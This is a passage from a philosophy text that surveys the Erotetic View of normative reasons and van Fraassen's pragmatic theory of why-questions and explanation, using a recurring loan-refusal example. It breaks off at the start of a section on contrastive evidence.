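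The view also counts as reasons some facts that the agent can't reason from. Suppose a building is on fire and John doesn't know it. John can't use this combined fact as a premise, because once he believed that the building was on fire, it would be false that he didn't know it. (Philosophers call such considerations "Moore-paradoxical", after G. E. Moore.) But the fact still explains why John ought to check on the building, and anyone else can cite it. Logins counts it as a normative explanatory reason and treats surprise parties like Nate's the same way.

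A drawback of Logins's account is that only reasoning reasons have weight. He takes his account of weight from the reasoning view, on which your promise to go to a restaurant outweighs the pleasure of watching television because adding the promise to the argument for television defeats that argument, while adding the pleasure to the argument for the restaurant does not. Explanatory reasons can't be weighed in this way because, by definition, they explain an ought that is already settled. Suppose that John's building is on fire and his fridge contains his favourite ice cream, but he knows neither fact. Because of the fire, it is not the case that he ought to check the fridge, so there is no such ought for the ice cream to explain.

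He welcomes this result, arguing that we compare reasons to find out what to do, and that we need to find out only while the matter is open. On a quiet evening, the ice cream might explain why John ought to look in the fridge. But if there is a fire, this view implies that the ice cream is not an explanatory reason at all, which is odd, because one would expect the fire to outweigh it.

### Benefits of belief, again

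The pragmatists' opponents, evidentialists, hold that only considerations that indicate the truth of a proposition can be reasons to believe it. Logins (2022), in *An Application of the Erotetic View*, describes the dispute as a stalemate in which each side relies on its judgments about cases, often similar ones. Thomas Kelly, an evidentialist, imagines an agnostic who thinks religious belief would be good for her and comes to believe after much time spent in ritual and among religious people. A despot who persecutes believers then seizes power. Her belief is now bad for her, but she will typically go on believing, which suggests that the belief was never based on its benefits. Pragmatists again compare belief with useful action. They argue that if exercise would make Joseph happier, he has a reason to exercise, and that if believing in God would make Mary happier, she likewise has a reason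 to believe.

The Erotetic View partly agrees with each side. As Daniel Drucker summarizes it in his review of *Normative Reasons*, the book these chapters come from, benefits can be explanatory reasons for belief but not reasoning reasons. So the mob's threat may explain why you ought to believe that the butler is guilty, but it can't be a premise in an argument for his guilt.

One question probably cannot deliver both halves. Stephen Finlay objects in *Why Reasons Are Explanations* (2024) that the question changes along the way. Evidence against the butler supports the conclusion that he did it, so it answers "Why is it true that he did it?" But the Erotetic View defines reasons for belief as answers to "Why *believe* that he did it?" An argument that answers this second question has to conclude that you ought to believe he did it, and the threat looks like a good premise for that conclusion.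 Pascal argued for belief in God in roughly this way.

Finlay considers two solutions. The first is to say that benefits are inappropriate answers whenever somebody is in doubt, but this seems ad hoc, since people do cite them to doubters. The second is to distinguish "Why is it *rational* to believe it?" from "Why *should* I believe it?" This would separate evidence from benefits, but the separation would come from using two questions rather than from the two readings of "why". This would be close to Hieronymi's treatment of the butler.

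### Does "why" need two meanings?

Drucker thinks the Erotetic View is the best available, but "why" doesn't seem ambiguous to him. Suppose you predict that the American politician Matt Gaetz will one day be Speaker of the House. If a shocked listener asks why, you might reply that a guru who has never been wrong told you so. A listener who believes you and asks why out of fascination wants to hear about the state of the Republican caucus instead. Neither answer would satisfy the other listener, but the difference in what they already accept seems to explain this well enough, without a second meaning for "why".

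He suspects that arguments and explanations are two varieties of one thing, and wants a defender of the view to say what that thing is. He doesn't think Salmon's point about irrelevant premises shows otherwise. Poker and gin rummy are both card games, even though a good hand in one may be worthless in the other, so perhaps an explanation is just an argument held to stricter standards. He also asks why we should sort answers this way when we could sort them in so many other ways. When committed Christians discuss why God allows suffering, they accept only answers that fit their faith, but nobody concludes from this that there is a special Christian kind of reason.

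Finlay goes further and says that "why" always asks for an explanation. Inferring two meanings from two uses is a familiar fallacy, and a simpler account of the two uses is that speakers leave words out. "Why jump in the pond?" can be short for "Why should I jump in the pond?" or for "Why did you jump in the pond?", as when an exasperated parent says it to a muddy toddler. We understand both by supplying the missing words, without supposing that "why" has changed its meaning.

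We can treat the argument-seeking reading the same way. According to Finlay, a person who asks "why" in this sense means something like "Why do you say that I should?" or "Why should I think that I should?" Biologists' findings explain why you claim that dolphins are not fish, but not why dolphins are not fish. If this is right, the two kinds of reason in the Erotetic View have little more in common than jadeite and nephrite, two minerals both called jade.

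Finlay's other argument concerns testimony. The fact that all marine biologists say dolphins are not fish is a good premise for concluding that they aren't, but it sounds wrong to call it a reason why they aren't, and Logins agrees. So the Erotetic View has to exclude it as inappropriate, and Finlay suspects it is inappropriate precisely because it doesn't explain anything.

Logins's account of lunch doesn't supply another answer, because it appealed to what would convince a doubter, and expert testimony often does that. He could accept testimony, so that "your doctor says you should" would be a reason to take the pills, and it does sound like one. Finlay can accept this too, because he treats "should" as relative to a body of information. The doctor's recommendation can explain why you should take the pills given the little that you know, even though it doesn't explain why you should take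 them given all the medical facts.

The two theories also disagree about whether asking for an explanation takes the thing explained for granted. Logins says it must. Finlay replies that we can ask what would make a claim true if it were true, and reject the claim when no good answer comes. A sceptical customer seems to do this when she asks why a mattress is worth three times the price of the others, since she wants an explanation and won't believe the claim until she gets one.

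"Because" raises a similar problem. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, compares two statements by a traveller named Mary. After a lecture on neurophysiology, she says that she is going to London because certain neurons of hers have fired. On another occasion, she says that she is going because John is there. Freitag considers what Mary gives up if the clause after "because" turns out to be false. If the lecturer was wrong about the neurons, she still intends to go and looks for another explanation of why she does. If she learns that John isn't in London, and she has no other reason to go, she abandons the trip.

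So in the sentence about neurons "because" is used to report an explanation, while in the sentence about John it is used to present the ground on which she holds her intention. Freitag claims only that the word has two *uses* and stays neutral on whether it has two meanings. His topic is motivating reasons, which he takes to be mental states, so his distinction isn't quite the one between arguing that someone ought to do something and explaining why she ought to. But his test shows that two uses of a word can differ systematically even if the word has a single meaning. Finlay may therefore be right that there is a single meaning, and the difference between arguing and explaining would still be just as important.

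### How far the two kinds of reason come apart

Rotkale (2023), in *Distinguishing Normative Reasons in Logins' Erotetic Theory*, challenges the examples without disputing the two meanings of "why". She argues that we can reinterpret the examples so that the same facts fill both roles, and that a consideration that supposedly serves only as an explanation may not be a good one.

The soup case could easily be reinterpreted. Logins lists the fact that there is nothing else in the house among those that explain why the children ought to eat soup, but it is also a rather good argument to give a child who insists on pizza. Conversely, victory seems to explain why the soldiers ought to go north at least as well as the general's order does, and presumably it explains why he gave the order.

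Logins replied to her in *Reasons Still Answer Questions* (2023), which explores several ways to defend his view. One relies on a point already made in the 2022 chapter, that a single fact, such as a promise, can play both roles. If the fact in the soup case or the army case also plays both roles, he would lose an example but could keep the theory. Losing the fire case would be a more serious problem for him, because there John can't use the fact in his reasoning.

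Schmidt (2024), in *Comment on Logins*, accepts Logins's example of the unnoticed fire but denies that the two kinds of reason are fundamentally distinct. If one fact explains another, people can normally infer the second from the first. Water freezes at 0°C because its molecules form a crystalline structure at that temperature, and someone who knows about the structure can infer the freezing. Likewise, whatever explains why you ought to do something can nearly always serve as a premise for concluding that you ought to do it. The exceptions, such as surprise parties and unnoticed fires, come from unusual interactions between the fact and the reasoner's own mind. But a premise for such a conclusion need not explain why it is true, because people can also reason from mere signs of what they ought to do, as Peter did from his intention to go to the florist's.

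She also denies that only reasoning reasons have weight. A private investigator named Priya is starting work on the murder of an aristocrat, and three things are true:

- The butler's fingerprints are on the weapon, and Priya doesn't believe this.
- The butler has no alibi, and Priya doesn't believe this.
- The butler is a convinced pacifist, and Priya doesn't believe this.

Priya can't reason from any of these facts, for the same reason that John can't reason from his ignorance of the fire. Yet the fingerprints and the missing alibi together give her a stronger reason to concentrate on the butler than either does alone, and his pacifism weakens the case for doing so. Schmidt concludes that the facts of a situation jointly determine what someone ought to do, whether or not she can think about them, so weighing isn't just something we do when we deliberate. This answers Logins's claim that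 comparing reasons has a point only while someone is unsure what to do, and it fits the ice cream example better than Logins's account does.

If explanatory reasons have weight, they may conflict with reasoning reasons. Gerhard's partner has cheated on him and has made sure he doesn't believe it. A highly reliable friend tells him that she would never cheat. The betrayal explains why he ought to leave her, but the friend's word is a good premise for concluding that he ought not to. Schmidt considers three possible replies for Logins and finds none attractive. The first is that Gerhard does wrong whatever he does, but such cases are common, and real dilemmas surely aren't. The second is that the two reasons can be weighed against each other, but it is hard to see how, since the betrayal can't enter Gerhard's reasoning and the friend's word explains nothing. The third is that both staying and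 leaving are permissible, but this fits poorly with a theory that defines reasons by what people *ought* to do.

One repair she suggests is to let reasons also answer "Why is *S permitted* to *F*?" This also helps when reasons are tied. If Homer has equally good reasons to stay in and to go out, there is nothing he ought to do, and so no ought to explain, but we can still explain why he may stay in. She prefers the more drastic option of denying that every good answer to the argument-seeking question is a reason.

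Gerhard's predicament may be less serious than it sounds. He ought to leave given everything that has happened, but he ought to stay given what he can know. These claims don't contradict each other, and most of us would accept both if we heard the story. The friend's testimony can explain the second claim, by the same relativisation that Finlay uses for testimony in general. Neither consideration then has to outweigh the other, because they answer different questions. But this solution helps Finlay more than Logins, since it means the friend's testimony explains something after all.

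### Whether and why

When Hieronymi says that a reason bears on a question, the question is usually a whether-question, such as whether the butler did it or whether to refuse Mira. Logins's questions begin with "why", and a consideration that bears on a whether-question may not answer the corresponding why-question. Mira's low income and her fifteen years of paid rent both bear on whether to refuse her, in opposite directions, but only the income answers "Why refuse her?" The rent answers "Why *not* refuse her?", so someone who never asks that question will miss it.

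A "why" that asks for an argument therefore seems to depend on a whether-question. The person asking wants to know whether the bank should refuse Mira, and asks for the argument that it should. A "why" that asks for an explanation comes after both speakers have accepted an answer to that question.

People who are wondering what to do may not be in a position to ask either kind of why-question. Finlay observes that deliberation often starts from a threat or an opportunity, as when you smell smoke, before we have thought of any options. A reason is always a reason *for* something, so we can't begin by looking for reasons when we have no options yet. He thinks that considerations first lead us to options without our thinking of those considerations as reasons. It makes sense to ask "Why choose this one?" only once we have a few options. No why-question corresponds to the earlier stage, and Finlay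 notes that Logins switches to asking "What am I to do?" when he writes about deliberation.

This makes it awkward to define reasons by why-questions alone. "Where should we eat?" is a question about what we ought to do, but "at the new ramen place" is not a reason. Logins has two replies. One is that where-questions ask us to specify an ought that is already in place (we are going to eat somewhere), while why-questions challenge the ought itself or ask for an explanation of it. The other is that "Where should we eat?" is a quick way of asking many why-questions, each about why we should eat at one restaurant rather than the others. "At the new ramen place" is then shorthand for whatever counts in favour of eating there.

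Davide Fassio raised a more general doubt in the title of a 2024 paper, *Are Reasons Answers to Questions?* One ground for such a doubt is that the Erotetic View may get the order of explanation backwards. The child in the pond gives you a reason to jump in even if nobody asks why you should. On the Erotetic View, this is because "a child is drowning" would be an appropriate answer. But it is natural to think the answer is appropriate *because* the child's danger is a reason to jump. If so, we already need to know what reasons are to tell which answers are appropriate. Logins can point to the lunch case, where what the questioner wants does seem to affect whether your ability to go is a reason, but it isn't obvious that anything similar is true of the drowning child.

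A *stated* justification can still be an answer. A fact about Mira's income can be a reason even if nobody mentions it, but the officer says his sentence to someone who wants to know something.

### If "why" always asks for an explanation

Even if Finlay is right, the officer has to work out which longer question Mira has in mind when she asks "Why should the bank refuse me?" She may want to know what makes it right for the bank to refuse her, and then he should tell her about the income requirement and her payslip. Or she may want to know why he says that the bank should refuse her, and then he can mention the stamp. Logins would say that "why" has a different sense in each question, while Finlay would say that she has left out different words. On both accounts, the stamp is a bad answer to the first question and a decent answer to the second.

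Finlay's two paraphrases of the doubter's question set different standards, however. "Why do you say that I should?" is about the speaker, so even a terrible reason can answer it. If the officer's reason for saying that the bank should refuse Mira is that her horoscope warned of debts, then the horoscope correctly explains why he says so. "Why should I think that I should?" is harder to answer, because a good answer must show why it is right for *her* to believe it, and the horoscope does not. Anyone who wants a justification to support a decision should ask the second question, since people can truthfully explain how they reached a view that nobody else has reason to share.

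The dispute matters more when a justification relies on someone's authority. Suppose the bank writes to Mira that a senior officer has reviewed her file and agrees with the refusal. If the officer is reliable, this is a good premise for someone who doubts the decision, and the Erotetic View might count it as a reason for refusing her. On Finlay's account, it explains why Mira, given how little she knows, should think the refusal was right, but not what made it right. To check the bank's figure against her payslips, she will have to write back and ask for it.

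## How contrast and relevance fix what counts as an explanation

Suppose Mira writes back and finds that the bank's figure matches her payslips. She now accepts that her income is too low and asks only for an explanation: "Why did the officer refuse me?" She could be asking why he refused her instead of approving the loan, or why he refused her outright instead of offering a smaller one. If the bank makes small loans to people whose income is below the minimum, her low income answers the first question but not the second.

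In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) proposed a theory of how context settles which question somebody has asked and what can answer it. At the time, most philosophers of science started from Carl Hempel's account, on which an explanation is an argument from a law of nature and some particular facts that shows the event was certain, or very likely, to happen. Van Fraassen objected that an explanation is an answer, not an argument or a proposition. A proposition is an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a man is a son only in relation to a parent, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions.

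### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question is a triple, *Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩:

- The *topic*, *P*, is the fact to explain.
- The *contrast class*, *X*, is a set of alternatives that includes *P*. The alternatives that didn't come about are the *foils*.
- The *relevance relation*, *R*, determines what sort of thing can count as an answer.

His example is a warped conductor in a power station. Someone who asks why it warped may want to know why this conductor warped and not that one, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. She could also be asking for different kinds of factor. She may want the events that led to the warping, such as somebody closing the wrong switch. If she already knows those, she may want the standing conditions that let them have this effect, such as a strong magnetic field. Or she may think, perhaps wrongly, that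 the warping serves a purpose in the station, and want to know what it is. "Why does the blood circulate?" is ambiguous in the same way, because "the heart pumps it" and "it brings oxygen to the tissues" can both be answers.

### Adam's apple and Sutton's banks

Van Fraassen's best-known example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, spells out some of the questions it could express:

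- Why did Adam eat the apple, rather than throw it away?
- Why did Adam eat the apple, rather than one of the other fruits?
- Why did Adam, rather than Satan, eat the apple?

"Because he was hungry" may be a good answer to the first question, but it doesn't answer the second, because a pear would have fed him just as well. Speakers can indicate the contrast by stressing "Adam" or "apple", but they often leave the listener to guess it. If nothing suggests a more specific contrast, Gijsbers takes the question to be why Adam ate the apple rather than not eating it.

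Contrast and relevance also affect each other. Van Fraassen points out that in a single conversation we might want to know the circumstances that led Adam to eat the apple rather than the pear (Eve offered him an apple) and his motives for eating it rather than refusing it. So he treats an answer as relevant to a topic only with respect to a contrast class, which is why *R* relates an answer to the pair ⟨*P*, *X*⟩.

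In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel made the point about contrast with a joke about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest in prison asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explains why he robs banks instead of, say, grocery stores.

In his answer, Sutton takes for granted that he is going to rob something, which is what the priest wanted him to explain. According to Gijsbers, if you ask why *P* rather than *Q*, you allow the other person to assume that one of the two was going to happen. This is why a contrastive question can be easier to answer than a plain one. In an example from Peter Lipton, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Gijsbers adds that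 the preference could explain his choice even if he hated plays, as long as he hated the older ones more.

### What a direct answer says

For van Fraassen, a direct answer to a why-question has the form

*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*.

The proposition *A*, the part after "because", is the *core* of the answer. The whole answer is true if and only if *P* is true, every other member of *X* is false, and *A* is true. It counts as an answer to this question only if *A* bears the relation *R* to *P* and *X*. The word "because" signals only that *A* is relevant in this way.

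He imagines somebody asking why he got up at seven. If the questioner wants the events that led to it, he can say, "Because the milkman's clatter woke me." If she wants a motive, he would say that there was no reason, really, and that the milkman had woken him and he got up from force of habit. He mentions the milkman waking him in both replies, but puts "because" in front of it only in the first.

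A why-question therefore has three presuppositions:

(a) Its topic is true.

(b) No other member of its contrast class is true.

(c) At least one proposition that bears the relevance relation to its topic and contrast class is true.

When Mira asks why the bank refused her and not her brother, her assumption that it lent to him falls under (b).

### When to reject the question

Let *K* be the background theory and factual information that people in a conversation accept. Van Fraassen says that a why-question *arises* in that conversation if *K* implies both (a) and (b) and doesn't imply that any presupposition is false. If the question doesn't arise, one should reject it instead of answering it.

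This treats (c) differently from the other two. We have to accept that the conductor warped before we can ask why it did, but we needn't already know that there is an answer, as long as nothing we accept rules one out. So a question can arise even though one of its presuppositions is false. Perhaps the bank refused Mira's brother too, and he borrowed the money from a friend and was too embarrassed to tell her. Her question still arises between her and the officer as long as they both believe that the bank lent it to him.

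The standard example of a question to reject involves *paresis*, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small proportion of them. If John has paresis, this is hard to explain on Hempel's account, because he was unlikely to get it even with untreated syphilis. Van Fraassen thinks we can explain why John has paresis and his brothers don't, since he had syphilis and they didn't. But if someone asks why John got it, out of all the people with untreated syphilis, we should reject the question. Cani (2016) argues in *The Pragmatics of explanation* that this question doesn't arise because medical knowledge implies that it has no answer.

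That seems to claim more than medicine has established. If doctors merely haven't found what sets these patients apart, then *K* doesn't rule out an answer, so by van Fraassen's definition the question does arise, and the right response is "I don't know." Van Fraassen's example from physics is better. Physics gives the probability that a uranium atom will decay in a given period, but on the usual understanding of the theory, there is nothing that could explain why a particular atom decayed now and not later.

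### Good answers and bad ones

A relevant answer can still be poor. Van Fraassen proposes three ways of evaluating the answer "Because *A*", though he is less confident in them than in the rest of the theory.

One is to ask how probable *A* is. If *K* implies that *A* is false, the answer is out.

Another test is how far *A* favours the topic over its foils. We already know that John has paresis, so relative to everything we know, the probability that he has it is 1 and no answer could raise it. The test therefore uses only part of *K*. Van Fraassen calls this part *K*(*Q*), and it consists of general theories and some facts that don't imply the topic. He admits that neither he nor anyone else can say much about how to select it, and leaves the choice to context.

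An answer *A* gets the highest marks if, together with *K*(*Q*), it implies that the topic is true and the foils are false. Otherwise its marks depend on how it redistributes the probabilities, and it can do well even if it makes the topic *less* likely. Suppose a thousand things might have happened. The one that did had a probability of 0.099, as did each of nine others, and the remaining 990 shared a probability of 0.01. An answer then lowers the probability of the actual event to 0.090 but leaves each of the other 999 with less than one chance in a thousand. The event is now far more probable than any of its rivals. By contrast, in an example of Nancy Cartwright's, someone explains why a poison ivy plant is alive by saying that it was sprayed with defoliant. That answer lowers the probability that the plant is alive and favours only the alternative that it is dead.

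In a trickier case, also from Cartwright, smokers in a certain population are no more likely than anyone else to have heart disease. But smokers have more heart disease than non-smokers both among people who exercise and among people who don't. The difference disappears in the population as a whole because more of the smokers exercise. Van Fraassen says that "because Tom smokes" still favours Tom's having heart disease, since it does so whether or not he exercises.

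The remaining test compares the answer with its rivals. A rival may be more probable or favour the topic more strongly. It may also *screen off* the answer, meaning that once we know the rival, the answer makes no further difference to the probability of the topic. At one university, women had a lower rate of admission than men because they tended to apply to the departments that rejected more people. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. Janet was rejected. If she applied in history, that fact screens off her being a woman and is a much better answer to why she was rejected.

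The same test could expose the officer. If he refuses people with Mira's accent equally often whatever they earn, her accent screens off her income. But an explanation can be screened off and still be good. In a deterministic process, a system's states one minute ago and two minutes ago may screen each other off, and both may be good explanations of its state now.

### The tower and its shadow

Hempel's account has another problem, which philosophers call the asymmetry of explanation. If a tower has height *h* and the sun is at an angle α above the horizon, the length of the tower's shadow is *l* = *h* / tan α. We can calculate the shadow's length from the height and the angle, or the height from the shadow's length and the angle. Both calculations fit Hempel's pattern, but only the first seems to explain anything, since the shadow isn't why the tower has that height.

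Van Fraassen answers with a story. A guest having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, complains that a tower's shadow is about to reach them and asks why it must be so long. The Chevalier explains that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. That height, together with the laws of optics, explains the length of the shadow.

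That night a housemaid tells the guest another version. The tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved to the point of madness. He had vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, and "that is why the tower had to be so high". In her account, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower. Van Fraassen concludes that the asymmetry comes from the relevance relation, and that a change of context can reverse it.

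Several critics have replied that the shadow explains nothing in the maid's story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the obvious response is that the Chevalier's *desire* for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height. Cani defends van Fraassen but concedes that the story doesn't solve the problem Hempel's critics raised. He thinks van Fraassen reinterpreted the problem and solved the new version.

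The critics seem to be right. There was no shadow on the terrace when the Chevalier chose the height, and he would have built the same tower even if clouds had then covered the sun for good. The story shows that people can ask about a tower's purpose as well as its causes, but not that an interest in purposes can turn an effect into a cause.

### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton's *difference condition* is about causes, unlike van Fraassen's tests for favouring, which are about probabilities. It requires an explanation of why *P* rather than *Q* to cite a cause of *P* and show that nothing corresponding to it was present in the case where *Q* did not happen.

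Suppose Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't. If Smith had syphilis and Jones never did, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, even though most people with syphilis never get paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, it doesn't explain the difference between them, although it is still a cause of Smith's paresis. A contrast can also make explaining harder. Suppose Kate won an essay prize that Frank also entered for. If both wrote good essays, we can't explain why she won rather than Frank just by saying that hers was good. We have to say that it was better than his.

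Mira and her brother have the same income, so her income fails the condition. Her accent might fail it too, since they presumably grew up in the same house. But if a different officer handled her brother's application, her officer's dislike of the accent could be the difference, because no such dislike affected his application.

Gijsbers thinks "rather than" expresses two different kinds of contrast here. Only one person could win the essay prize, so explaining why Kate won also explains why Frank didn't. But Smith and Jones could both have had paresis. To explain why Smith has it and Jones doesn't, we need two explanations, which apply the same generalisation to Smith, who had syphilis, and to Jones, who hadn't. Gijsbers calls this comparison of two cases a *contrast of parallels*, whereas a contrast class compares the possible outcomes of a single case.

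The question about Mira's brother is a contrast of parallels, because the bank could have lent to both of them. A full answer has to explain both why it refused her and why it accepted him, so details about Mira's file alone aren't enough. If the bank could have funded only one more loan, a single comparison of the two applications would have been enough.

### Can any truth explain any other?

Van Fraassen places no formal limit on the relevance relation. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argued that this makes his theory trivial. Cani quotes a later version of the derivation by Kitcher, which works for any two truths. Take two that have nothing to do with each other:

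*A* = Hieronymi's office is on the third floor.

*B* = The officer refused Mira.

We can now construct a why-question with topic *B*, contrast class *X* = {*B*, not-*B*}, and relevance relation *R* = {⟨*A*, ⟨*B*, *X*⟩⟩}. In logic, a relation is a set of pairs, so a set containing this one pair is a relation. *A* is the only thing that bears *R* to the topic and contrast class.

All three presuppositions are true. The officer did refuse Mira, so the topic is true and its only foil is false. *A* is also true and bears *R* to them. The question arises if the people in the conversation know about the refusal and don't believe anything that rules out *A*. Its only direct answer is that the officer refused Mira because Hieronymi's office is on the third floor. The derivation uses no fact about offices or loans, so any truth can explain any other.

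Kitcher and Salmon's more famous example, which uses a less contrived relation, is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. The contrast class contains the other dates in 1963 on which he might have died, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then be an answer. Kitcher and Salmon think we should refuse the question, because astral influence isn't a relevance relation in modern science.

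Van Fraassen's tests for good answers don't remove the difficulty. The planets would presumably fail the second test, since nothing in modern science suggests that they favoured 22 November over any other date. But failing the test would only make the astrological answer a bad one, and Kitcher and Salmon object to counting it as an answer at all. Comparing an answer with its rivals doesn't help in the case of Hieronymi's office either, because the question there has been set up to have no rival answers.

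Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, follow Alan Richardson in replying that Kitcher and Salmon misread van Fraassen's theory. Elsewhere in his book, van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". So accepted science determines which factors are relevant, and the interests of the person asking select among those. Astrology isn't accepted science, so van Fraassen can reject the Kennedy question just as his critics do. Lloyd and Anderson think Kitcher and Salmon made a basic mistake in examining how he would grade answers to a question that everyone agrees he should reject.

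This is a fair reading of the sentence they quote, but it doesn't fit everything he says. His list of events that might be relevant to the warped conductor includes spells cast by witches, because evaluating answers comes later. At that later stage, scientists can reject answers that cite spells by denying that anyone has ever cast one that worked. They can't deny the positions of the planets, so only the limit on relevance can rule out answers that cite those.

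The reply also has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting theory "rather deflationary", because it relies mostly on accepted science to separate explanations from other statements. Scientists sometimes agree that a model is true but argue about whether it *explains* a phenomenon, and van Fraassen's theory does little to settle such disputes. One could answer on his behalf that no more ambitious theory has succeeded. Kitcher and Salmon think he faces a dilemma. Without constraints on relevance, anything can count as an explanation. With constraints strong enough to prevent this, he has to admit that theories have an objective explanatory virtue beyond fitting the observable facts, which his empiricism rules out.

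### Dependence as a limit on relevance

People who don't share van Fraassen's empiricism can limit relevance more directly by requiring that the topic depend on the answer in some objective way, usually causally. A rough test is whether the event would still have happened if the supposed explanation had been different. For example, the officer would still have refused Mira if Hieronymi had moved to the second floor, so by this test Hieronymi's location doesn't explain the refusal.

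Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, combine this idea with van Fraassen's interest in conversation. They assume that "why" and "because" convey relations of dependence, and explain most of the rest by what speakers and listeners know and want. For example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she was just in Rome. If he didn't know about the trip, he can infer that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside, but if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, he will still be puzzled.

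They also recall a case in which making something less surprising doesn't explain it. A man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Learning about the pills would make this less surprising to somebody who didn't know his sex, but the pills had nothing to do with it.

Dependence also accounts for the tower example. The tower's height depended on the Chevalier's vow, because he would have built a shorter tower if he had wanted a shorter shadow, but it didn't depend on any actual shadow. The guest's interests can lead him to ask about the vow, but they don't affect what the height depended on.

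The rough test needs refining, because if Alice also visited a tanning salon, she would have been tanned even without the sun in Rome, but the sun may well have tanned her. Philosophers who analyse causation in this way usually hold some other factors fixed, though they disagree about which. The officer's case may have the same structure if he disliked Mira's accent but would have refused her for her income anyway.

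Using dependence as a standard for correct explanations does not restrict what "why" can mean, though some would object that it does. Shaheen (2010), in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions*, argues that nothing in the meaning of "why" calls for a causal answer, or even a scientifically respectable one, since we understand religious explanations as answers even if we reject them. This seems true of the word, but the standard only determines which answers are correct. An astrologer who says that Kennedy died that day because of the planets has understood the question and given a false answer. That seems a more natural verdict than van Fraassen's, that the question never arose.

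### Does context make explanations true?

On van Fraassen's theory, and on several later ones, context helps determine whether a sentence like "*P* because *A*" is true, as well as helping us choose a useful explanation. Carroll (2020), in *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?*, divides this view into the *Relevance Thesis*, that the truth of such a sentence depends on which relevance relation the context selects, and the *Contrastivity Thesis*, that it depends on a contrast the context supplies. Carroll finds the combination enticing but thinks both theses are mistaken.

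If the Contrastivity Thesis is right, Sutton's sentence "I rob banks because that's where the money is" could be true when he says it to another robber and false when he says it to the priest. Another view is that it is true in both conversations but doesn't help the priest. Ordinary reactions give this second view some support, since the priest might accuse Sutton of dodging the question but would hardly accuse him of saying something false.

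The case is different when the speaker states the contrast. "I rob banks *instead of earning an honest living* because that's where the money is" does sound false, or at least incomplete, since other people know where the money is and don't rob banks. But someone who rejects both theses can agree with that, because the contrast is part of the sentence. Likewise, "I refused you and not your brother because your income is below the minimum" is false in any conversation.

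So someone judging a stated justification doesn't need to settle the dispute about context, as long as they write out the full question, including its contrast, before deciding whether the justification answers it.

### Relative to a question, relative to opinion

Even if explanations are relative to questions, and people ask whatever interests them, the quality of an explanation doesn't have to be a matter of opinion. Similarly, whether a town is far away depends on where you start, but once you name the starting point, nobody's opinion affects the distance.

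Once a question is fixed, people's opinions affect which answer they will accept but don't change which answer is right. Suppose Mira asks why a loan officer refused her loan rather than approving it, and she wants to know what his decision depended on. If it depended on her accent, then her accent is a correct answer, even if the officer has convinced himself that he only looked at her income and his manager believes him.

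The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between interests affecting what people want explained and interests affecting what counts as an explanation of it. One audience may want to understand the photoelectric effect and another the bending of starlight by the sun, which is no problem for traditional theories of explanation. Those theories would be threatened if people's interests still determined whether something was an explanation after they had fully specified what they wanted to explain. The encyclopedia interprets van Fraassen as making this second, stronger claim.

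Opinion could get into his theory in two ways. The first is through the relevance relation. If *R* could be any relation, somebody could choose "would satisfy the person asking", and then whatever satisfied her would be an answer. Requiring dependence prevents this.

The second is through *K*, the accepted background, which determines whether a question arises and how good an answer is. Lloyd and Anderson try to show that this doesn't leave explanation to individual opinion. In their example, Bill sees that only one person in a study developed lung cancer, and asks what in the participants' smoking histories explains it. Jane accepts a theory on which smoking history matters, and answers that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer. If he learned this from a tarot reader, he isn't entitled to reject the question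 and can say at most that he doesn't know the answer. He may reject it only if he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant.

A whole scientific community can be wrong, though. Lloyd and Anderson accept that people with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence shouldn't reject the question about Kennedy. They argue that we can find out what is objectively relevant only through our best theories, so a realist and an empiricist will ask, answer and reject the same questions in practice. This is plausible as a claim about how we find out what is relevant, but it doesn't follow that relevance *consists* in what our theories accept. Smoking presumably caused lung cancer before anyone had a theory about it. Lloyd and Anderson don't deny this, and say only that the practice of explanation can't settle the dispute between realists and empiricists. Cani likewise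 argues that someone who adopts van Fraassen's account of why-questions can still be a realist about the answers. When Rutherford explained how atoms scatter particles by describing their internal structure, physicists wanted that sort of answer partly because of their interests, but we can still take him to have described what atoms are really like.

The interests of whoever is answering affect which question gets an answer. Suppose Mira's bank officer really did refuse her because her income was below the minimum, while a colleague waived that minimum for her brother as a favour. The bank would probably rather explain why it refused Mira than why it treated her and her brother differently.

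## Evidence for one answer rather than another

If the bank also makes small loans, Mira's low income can't explain why the officer refused to lend her anything. It doesn't seem to justify that refusal either, although it may well justify refusing her the full amount. *Contrastivists* think justification always works this way. On their view, a consideration supports a belief or an action only in comparison with particular alternatives, much as an explanation in van Fraassen's theory depends on a contrast class.

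It is easiest to test this on evidence, because we can put numbers on how strongly it supports something.

### Three suspects

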